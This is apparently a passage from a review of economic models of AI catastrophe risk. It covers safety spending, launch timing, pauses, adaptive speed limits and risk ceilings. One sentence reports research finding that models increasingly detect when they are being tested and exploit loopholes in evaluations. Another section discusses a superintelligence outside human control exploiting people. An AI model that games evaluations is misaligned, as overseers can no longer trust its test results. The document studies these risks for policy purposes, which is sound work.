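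Some safety spending could increase the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable, and that outsiders find it hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. For example, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. If the method brings dangerous systems closer without making them much safer, its effectiveness is negative and no spending on it is justified.

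### Early money and late money

In Jones's model, a dollar spent at any time before the danger arrives does the same good. Gan gives a reason to spend early. Knowledge gained from safety research today can reduce every later risk. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for ten years, and a discovery would halve it from then on. The discovery cuts the total risk by about 5 percentage points if researchers make it now, but only about 2.5 if they make it in five years.

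Gan applies this idea to a single AI company over 18 months, during which its systems progress from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. The company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. With 5% going to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the company diverts more computing power from serving customers and uses much of it for safety early in the period, the chance falls to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

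These large improvements follow from an assumption about how effective safety research is, not from a measurement. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a judgment from the AI Futures Project, which Gan takes to mean that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. In the model, half of the learning requires no computing power set aside for safety, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

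The advantage of early spending also depends on knowledge keeping its value. In Gan's baseline, what researchers learn from today's systems works just as well on much more capable ones. If it doesn't, later researchers will know better what to study, and some of the early money will have gone on problems that no longer matter. The case for early spending is therefore strongest for work that is likely to last, such as training researchers or building the means to test AI systems, and weaker for techniques designed around one generation of models. Gan also notes that some earlier economic models favour the opposite timing, with societies shifting resources towards safety as they grow richer.

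### What the world spends now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at under $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. That figure is now far out of date. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, whose grants come to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Donors alone may spend more in 2026 than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package would spend on AI risk.

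The total is approximate. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million includes work on biological threats and on AI's effects on young people. But the total also omits spending by governments and AI companies. Companies may well spend more than donors, but they rarely publish figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the few, which covers a single week. For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

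Whatever the exact total, it is small compared with investment in AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) implies that investors and companies put more than $500 into AI for every dollar from these donors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes safety spending as close to zero percent of global GDP and calls the underinvestment "colossal". A small share doesn't prove underinvestment, since safety research might need far less money than data centres, but there is good reason to expect it. Each company bears the full cost of its own caution while the whole world shares the benefit, and Jones told Gilson that a company that slows down may expect its rivals to create the same danger anyway.

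The next table shows how much each budget would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. It uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices and counts only American lives. The last two columns compare that reduction with the risk per decade according to the outsider (1.4%) and the optimist (0.016%).

| Yearly budget for ten years | Required fall in risk (percentage points) | Share of the outsider's risk | Share of the optimist's risk |
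|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion (donors in 2026) | 0.003 | 0.2% | 18% |
| $100 billion (a third of 1% of US GDP) | 0.15 | 11% | More than all of it |
| $310 billion (1% of US GDP) | 0.48 | 34% | More than all of it |

In his slides, Jones calls the $100 billion budget straightforward to justify. For the optimist it would be a waste however well researchers spent it, because removing the entire risk is worth less than that. To justify it, the outsider would need to believe that it could remove about a ninth of the risk, or about a twentieth with Shulman and Thornley's less cautious prices. That could be true, but it is a much stronger claim than today's spending requires, which is only that the money removes one part in 500 of the risk. A considerable increase is therefore easy to defend, and the results of each increase would provide some of the missing evidence about the next.

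## What precaution costs and how much risk the benefits of AI would justify

Safety research mainly costs money. Delaying AI makes people wait for whatever good the technology would have done, and some of them will die first. A permanent ban would give up those benefits altogether. The running example gives long delay a cost of 8, but that number is invented. A real estimate requires deciding what AI would be worth if it went well, and to whom. Recent answers differ so much that the highest extinction risk worth accepting for those benefits ranges from 0.28% to 97%.

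### The surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for his warnings about existential risk. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas nobody alive today has a safe alternative. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

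His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that everyone would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If the yearly risk stays constant at *m*, life expectancy is 1 ÷ *m*, which here is about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

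(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risks of death without and with superintelligence, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life in each case. People can expect *q*₀ ÷ *m*₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch, and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁ ÷ *m*₁ with one. The launch is better if

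*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67%. On this reasoning, even a fairly modest medical gain would justify a risk above the pessimist's 20%.

These averages combine people whose interests conflict. If everyone stood to gain 20 years, someone with 10 years left would benefit from a launch at any risk below 67%, but a child with 70 years left would benefit only below 22%. Bostrom notes that policymakers often give extra weight to the worst off. He thinks this weighting would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the ill and the poor have the least to lose from a risky launch and the least time to wait.

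### How long to wait

Many supporters of delay want to build superintelligence eventually, once it is safer. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch. In his basic timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. If *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*), and the delay that maximises life expectancy is

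*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula compares two effects of waiting a little longer. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the effect of the safety research is larger. The table applies the formula to the pessimist's initial risk of 20%.

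| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is short when research is slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Bostrom finds that most of the best delays last less than ten years. A long delay is best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. The optimist, who puts the risk at 0.12%, should launch immediately at any believable rate of progress.

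In this model, the running example's cost of 8 corresponds to a delay of about three and a half years, which would deprive people alive today of 8% of the life they could expect from a safe launch. If the risk roughly halved every year, that delay would remove 90% of it, as the long delay does in the example. If the risk fell by only 10% a year, removing 90% of it would take 22 years. By then about 42% of the people now alive would have died, and the cost would be about 41. Even the pessimist should then prefer doing nothing to delaying.

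Bostrom's more elaborate versions of his model change the best delay somewhat. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the delay, because centuries of extra life count for less. So does assuming that people value additional years less when they already expect many. That assumption seems realistic, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Medical progress without superintelligence could make a bigger difference. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%.

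Bostrom's main practical recommendation comes from a version in which safety research speeds up once a superintelligent system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. A month's pause then reduces the risk more than a month's pause earlier. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that researchers can safely study a dangerous system in a laboratory, and that whoever controls it can stop. Bostrom says that any developer's lead over the others is only a few months, so a company acting alone could manage only the shortest of the pauses he recommends before a competitor caught up.

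Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the "impersonal" view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. He also writes that nobody fully controls the timing of AI, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### A planner who would refuse a 0.3% risk

Other calculations allow far less risk. In the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that would take over the economy. Economic growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies immediately if it doesn't. In their preferred version, the planner goes ahead only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The optimist's estimate is under this limit, while the pessimist's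 is about 70 times the limit.

The planner would also accept certain extinction, but only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would prefer this, because they would live about 183 more years on average instead of 40.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk, even at the low level they associate with LeCun. The comparison with LeCun is misleading because the calculation begins after AI has already taken over, and assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by another 1% chance 50 years later. LeCun's estimate of the total risk, which Growiec and Prettner list as below 0.01%, is about 200 times lower than those two chances combined.

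### From 0.28% to 97%

One cause of the difference is how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists measure this with a number that Growiec and Prettner call θ (theta). When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The next table shows how much this matters, with Bostrom's thresholds for comparison.

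| Calculation | Benefit if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 2 | Growth of 30% a year | 0.001% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | Growth of 30% a year | 0.28% |
| Bostrom | 20 more years of life | 33% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | Growth of 30% a year | 45% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, finds the same sensitivity in a simpler model. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using it until

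value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and each person consumes about $40,000 a year. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because survival becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. When θ is 1, it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. When θ is 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

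Jones then doubles the yearly risk to 2%. The right-hand side drops to 5, which is already less than 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even when θ is 1. Jones made up both risk figures and considers either one possible. Doubling the yearly risk, which nobody can measure, therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

The 0.28% limit also depends on an assumption about the value of life. The figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. This puts them at 99.5% of the ceiling on well-being, so unlimited wealth could add less than half a percent. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure and keeping everything else the same raises the planner's limit from 0.28% to about 16%. That is still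 below the pessimist's estimate, but the planner would then allow AI development at many of the probabilities that experts give.

Longer lives account for most of the remaining gap to 97%. Economic growth lets people consume more in the same number of years, but a second car is worth less than the first. Extra years of healthy life lose value much more slowly. Jones therefore finds that even a cautious society could accept a large risk of extinction if AI greatly reduced ordinary deaths, since the risk and the benefit are both measured in lives. But the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model cares about humanity's consumption over time and doesn't count individual deaths from old age. That planner considers one generation living for 1,400 years no better than about 20 successive generations living ordinary lives.

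### Counting future generations

It is easy to add future generations to Bostrom's first calculation. Let *F* be the number of years that future people would live, divided by the number of people alive today. Extinction would destroy those years as well, so a launch is worthwhile only if

(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*,

or *x* < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + *F*). If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, *F* is a million and the threshold falls from 97% to 0.14%. Including future people thus lowers Bostrom's answer below that of the cautious planner.

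This version assumes that superintelligence would not benefit future people. If it made their lives twice as good, the threshold would be about 50%. But future people could still receive most of that benefit if the present generation waited until the technology was safer, so their interests are a much stronger reason for delay than for a ban.

On the impersonal view, the loss from waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would eliminate it, the timing formula gives a best delay of 29 years, compared with eight months when the yearly loss is 2.5%. Both results are for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk.

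### What people alive today want

Even someone who rejects the impersonal view might object that existing people want more than long lives for themselves. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!*, complaining that Bostrom considers people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

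Bostrom thinks people's wishes for one another roughly cancel out. An old man may want a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for his. But no opposite wish cancels the desire for humanity to continue. Someone who valued humanity's survival ten times as much as their own 1,400-year life would accept a risk of only about 9%. This desire seems real but limited, since governments plan how to store nuclear waste for centuries but spend far more on people alive now.

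Life expectancy also doesn't reflect how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 20% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of the population. A lottery that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would permit such a lottery. Bostrom claims only that a launch at that level of risk could raise life expectancy, and the lottery shows why this isn't enough to make the launch acceptable.

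The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation that puts only that patient at risk. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is alarmed that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

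Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as a dying patient whom AI might have saved. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so the consent objection is stronger against a risky launch than against a delay. The objection is strongest when a private company decides alone and weaker when elected governments decide after public debate, although those governments would still be imposing the risk on other countries.

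### How precaution could raise the risk

Besides losing some of AI's benefits, a precaution could make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He calls them plausible but provides no data on how likely they are, and direct evidence is scarce because nobody has tried to halt AI development worldwide.

Some precautions could concentrate power. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful system of control, which could outlast the emergency. A ban that exempted national security could move AI work into the military, which would leave the public knowing less about it and might make a coup easier. These risks apply to enforced bans and long moratoriums, but hardly to safety research, published test results or a pause by one company.

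How intrusive it would be to enforce a pause depends largely on hardware. As long as the most advanced systems need huge data centres, inspectors could check that those centres are idle, as Bostrom suggests for a short agreement between the US and China. If a pause lasted until ordinary computers could run dangerous systems, enforcement would have to reach into homes and offices. Rapid development could also concentrate power. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI system to eventually dominate the others, because software is easy to copy and small advantages grow. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason to keep a pause short and its enforcement narrow, but not a clear reason to prefer a race.

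A more immediate worry is that cautious developers will lose their lead to careless ones. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 10% risk and its rival's would carry 30%. If the careful company is sure to finish first, the total risk is 10%. Extra precautions that halve its own risk to 5% would still raise the total above 10% if they gave the rival more than a one-in-five chance of finishing first. The narrow lead that Bostrom describes is some evidence for this concern. The concern applies mainly to delays longer than the lead, and a few weeks of testing would rarely be long enough to matter.

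An international agreement would reduce this problem if countries kept to it, but they might not. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. However, that treaty had no inspections, and a giant data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory, so the Soviet case is a weaker argument against an AI agreement with inspectors than against one that relies on trust.

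A badly designed pause could do harm even if everyone obeyed it. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Rules could also keep companies busy with paperwork that made nobody safer. If a pause stopped the training of new models while chips kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. If computing power doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as much as before, and society would have had no experience of the systems in between. Nobody knows whether such a leap would be more dangerous than steady progress, and it would depend on how much safety research had achieved in the meantime.

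A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Leaders will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer. But pauses do sometimes end on time. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. They were a small community with a shared interest in continuing, which would not be true of a worldwide political movement against AI. A pause on AI would be less likely to become permanent if it had an expiry date than if it were a ban with no stated end.

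Delay would also postpone the use of advanced AI against other threats, such as engineered diseases. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) describes a model in which faster technological development never raises existential risk overall and may lower it, because technology that makes people safer can arrive sooner. Growiec and Prettner doubt that delay would sacrifice much protection. They estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of 10 or 100. They add that AI could make those weapons either more or less dangerous.

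Their most worrying figures imply that humanity would last about 3,000 years without advanced AI, a yearly extinction risk of about 0.03%. A ten-year delay would then expose people to about 0.3 percentage points of risk that a perfectly protective AI could have removed. That is nearly three times the optimist's estimate of the danger from AI, but a tiny fraction of the pessimist's 20%. The argument that delay sacrifices protection is therefore much more persuasive to people who already think AI is safe. It also applies mostly to general delays, because a government that restricts a model's public release can still let hospitals and vaccine researchers use it.

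### The same probability, different choices

Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can disagree about delay even more than the optimist and the pessimist do. Suppose both put the risk at 20% and expect it to fall by 10% a year, so that removing 90% of it takes 22 years. One cares only about people alive today and estimates that this delay would lose 41 units of value. The other counts a million years of future generations and estimates a loss close to zero. In the original example, the optimist and the pessimist were only about 18 units apart on long delay, entirely because they assigned different probabilities to catastrophe.

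Forecasts of AI's benefits also differ. Growiec and Prettner break the future into four steps: whether AI that outperforms people at all valuable work arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals match human ones at first, and whether it then corrects those goals itself as new information comes to light. If the chance is 50% at each step, the risk of catastrophe is 19% and the chance of a takeover that leads to lasting abundance is 6%. If such AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, but only 10% likely to go wrong at each of the last two steps, the risk is 15% and the chance of abundance is 65%. People with these two sets of beliefs would give similar answers in a survey about catastrophe, but the second group would lose far more by giving up AI.

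Optimists are divided in the same way. Some put the risk at 0.12% because they expect AI to remain an ordinary technology, and they should think a delay would do little harm. Others expect AI to transform medicine but remain under control, so they think each year of delay would mean millions of avoidable deaths.

People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for humans might have reasons to keep them alive. If several such systems competed for what people produce, one that took too much would drive people to its rivals. A single system could still gain more by taxing a productive population for a long time than by plundering it once. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish or escape the AI and it cares little about the future.

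This argument depends on people producing something useful to the AI that it can't make itself with fewer resources. If the AI could use the same land and energy more productively without people, it would have little reason to leave those resources to them. Still, the argument is a reason to give some weight to outcomes short of extinction. If losing control of AI would destroy half the value at stake instead of all of it, the break-even probability of modest precaution in the running example would double from 2% to 4%.

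These disagreements matter much less for short precautions. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would lose about 0.2 units from a month of testing before launch. If the testing removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk was above 2%, even for someone who gave future generations no weight.

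## Acting now, waiting for evidence, and rules that adapt

Delaying a technology can be worthwhile because of what people learn in the meantime, as well as the risk it removes. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of bringing a permanent gain of 10 and a 40% chance of causing a permanent loss of 10. Going ahead at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect but shrink the gain to 9, waiting would be worth 5.4 on average (0.6 × 9), because people would go ahead only if they expected the gain. The difference of 3.4 is the option value of waiting, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until better evidence arrives.

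Waiting has this value only if the harm is hard to undo. Otherwise people could try the technology and withdraw it if it went badly. Useful evidence also has to arrive in the meantime, or they will face the same risk a year later for a smaller benefit. An AI catastrophe would be about as irreversible as harm can be, so the argument depends mostly on whether that evidence will arrive. Delay causes irreversible losses too, since someone who dies waiting for a cure can't benefit from it later.

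### What evidence is worth in the running example

An outsider who gives the optimist and the pessimist equal weight should choose modest precaution, which has an expected loss of 6.03. If they could learn which expert was right before choosing, they would do nothing if it was the optimist (a loss of 0.12) and choose long delay if it was the pessimist (a loss of 10). Those losses average 5.06, so the value of information is 6.03 − 5.06, or 0.97.

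Real evidence would shift the weights without settling which side is right. In the table below, the outsider starts with 50% on each side, and the evidence is equally likely to favour either one.

| Pessimist's weight after the evidence | Best choices | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | Modest precaution either way | 0 |
| 20% or 80% | Modest precaution either way | 0 |
| 10% or 90% | Modest precaution or long delay | 0.10 |
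| 5% or 95% | No precaution or long delay | 0.52 |
| 0% or 100% | No precaution or long delay | 0.97 |

Evidence that moves the weight to 45% or 55% is worth nothing for this decision because it would not change the choice. Even evidence that left the outsider 90% sure would capture only about a tenth of the possible gain. The best crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration was expected to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030, far too little to change this outsider's mind. It could matter more to someone near a threshold. For an outsider who starts at 10%, a shift of five points either way is worth about 0.22, because a fall to 5% would lead them to drop the precaution.

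Modest precaution is never more than 1 unit worse than the best choice, so perfect information is worth less than 1 unit. This is also why modest precaution did well under minimax regret. If the only options were no precaution and long delay, the outsider would choose delay, with an expected loss of 9.01, and perfect information would be worth 3.95. A middle option with a small downside therefore partly substitutes for knowing who is right.

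These figures also limit how long a decision should be postponed. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today lose about 0.2 units for each month of waiting, so even perfect information would justify a wait of just under five months at most. Someone who gives weight to future generations could wait much longer. But the outsider can usually take modest precautions now and revise them when the evidence comes, provided that the first step is reversible.

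### When proof comes too late

The evidence dilemma is hardest when evidence that would convince everyone arrives too late to act on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

Suppose the outsider in the running example takes no precaution while waiting for perfect information. If the pessimist is right and the information comes too late, the expected loss is 20 instead of 10. Waiting then beats immediate modest precaution only if the chance that the information comes too late is below about 19%. At a 50% chance, waiting has an expected loss of 7.56, against 6.03 for acting now.

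The evidence may not come in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Events could also move faster than institutions can respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the last century's discoveries compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

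Some people expect a smaller disaster to serve as a warning. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 16% chance of a warning by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A government that waits for a warning could easily wait a decade, and the warning might not settle the dispute.

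Acting too early can also fail, because technology can quickly make a rule outdated. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to correct the threshold.

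### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People can learn about a technology's dangers as time passes or by using it, and how fast society should adopt the technology depends on which kind of learning occurs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied learning over time and, as Gan summarises their result, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. If people will learn about the dangers anyway, there is good reason to limit how much depends on the technology until they do. Joshua Gans (2025), an economist not to be confused with Gan, found that when people learn from adoption itself, faster adoption is generally better, because slowing it delays the evidence.

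Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Side effects on how people work or think might take years to appear at any pace of development, but developers can test a model only after they build it. Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and then pause before full release relies on the second point.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Scaling further increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. The firm is more willing to scale up than society is, because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

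For example, suppose society would gain 10 from a good technology and lose 10 from a bad one, while the firm would gain 10 but lose only 5. Society should stop if the chance that the technology is bad is above 50%, but the firm will stop only if it is above 67%.

The regulator doesn't know how skewed the firm's interests are or what it has learned, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result across all these possibilities. They consider taxes as well as limits, and prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves the best guarantee. For each period *t* the regulator sets a cap on the level of the technology, and the firm's penalty is

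zero if level at *t* ≤ cap at *t*, and prohibitive otherwise.

The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with its own information. The regulator learns more as time passes or the technology grows, and adjusts later caps.

The proof compares the speed limit with direct control by the regulator. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and no rule can do better than direct control. The proof therefore only has to show that the speed limit never does worse on average. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stops short, it must have seen bad news or be waiting for more information. Because the firm is more eager to proceed than society is, anything that makes it hesitate is an even stronger reason for society to hesitate. In the example, a firm that privately learns there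 is a 70% chance of harm will stop, and society benefits from information the regulator never had. A firm that learns the chance is 60% will go up to the cap, as the regulator would have done.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through. For example, a subsidy for going right up to the limit might look equally good at first, but the regulator would later do better to cancel it so that a firm with bad news felt free to stop. This matters because companies may not take a limit seriously if they expect the government to abandon it.

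The theorem deals with ignorance about the firm, but it does not resolve the dispute between optimists and pessimists. In the model, the regulator and the firm start from the same probability that the technology is dangerous. A regulator who started from the optimist's probability might set a cap too high for any company to reach, while one who started from the pessimist's might allow very little. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

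In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot.

The absence of a catastrophe only weakly supports that verdict. A pessimist who spread a 20% risk evenly over the years to 2100 would have expected less than a 1% chance of catastrophe in the three years after the letter. The argument from learning is better, since researchers who had stopped at GPT-4 couldn't have studied later systems. But a six-month pause would only have delayed that learning.

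### Capping the risk and the delay together

A regulator could also limit the danger directly and let the pace of development adjust. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays under a ceiling and that no stage of AI development arrives more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival country from taking the lead. Whether both guarantees are possible depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

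The setting is the same as in Gan's study of safety spending, a company whose AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing top experts. At each moment,

monthly risk = [danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed] × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the risk. Slowing down spreads the same steps forward over more months, so it doesn't change the total danger from taking them, but it does lengthen the time spent running dangerous models. Slowing down therefore helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cut AI development to 7.7% of a laboratory's computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

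Without any safety knowledge, the final model would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 57, and removing that excess takes about 5.8 halvings. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the laboratory has 30 months. That is enough unless safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes, in which case no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

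Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if safety research is somewhat more productive. For the first year, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development schedule a year late with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

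| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (assumed value = 1) | Can it guarantee both promises? | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance falls to 2%. Better evidence about productivity would therefore help a regulator even if it didn't help settle who was right about the overall risk. It could show that a promise that had seemed impossible can be kept, or make a feasible promise much less burdensome.

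The size of these benefits depends on the judgments of one group of forecasters. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the idea of a ceiling near 1% a month for each company all come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain. As in the spending study, Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the group's judgments and chose many of the other inputs, such as how fast computing power grows. Gan presents the results as a scenario, not as estimates.

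A 75% risk within 18 months is far above even the pessimist's 20% by 2100. Gan shows that the productivity thresholds stay the same at a lower risk if the ceiling falls in proportion. But if the ceiling stayed the same and the full-speed risk were only about 13%, the same reasoning would require roughly 7 months of learning, and keeping both promises might be possible with safety research a quarter as productive as Gan assumes. At the optimist's level of risk, a fixed ceiling would never slow anyone down, so an optimist could accept one as long as they trusted whoever measured the risk.

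A monthly ceiling on risk is also looser than it sounds, because the risk accumulates. Gan's ceiling allows each of three companies a risk of about 1.6% a month, or 4.9% in total. Staying at that limit for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk falls to 8% in the scenario because the laboratory learns so much before it builds anything more dangerous. The AI Futures Project itself notes that 1% a month is permissive compared with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

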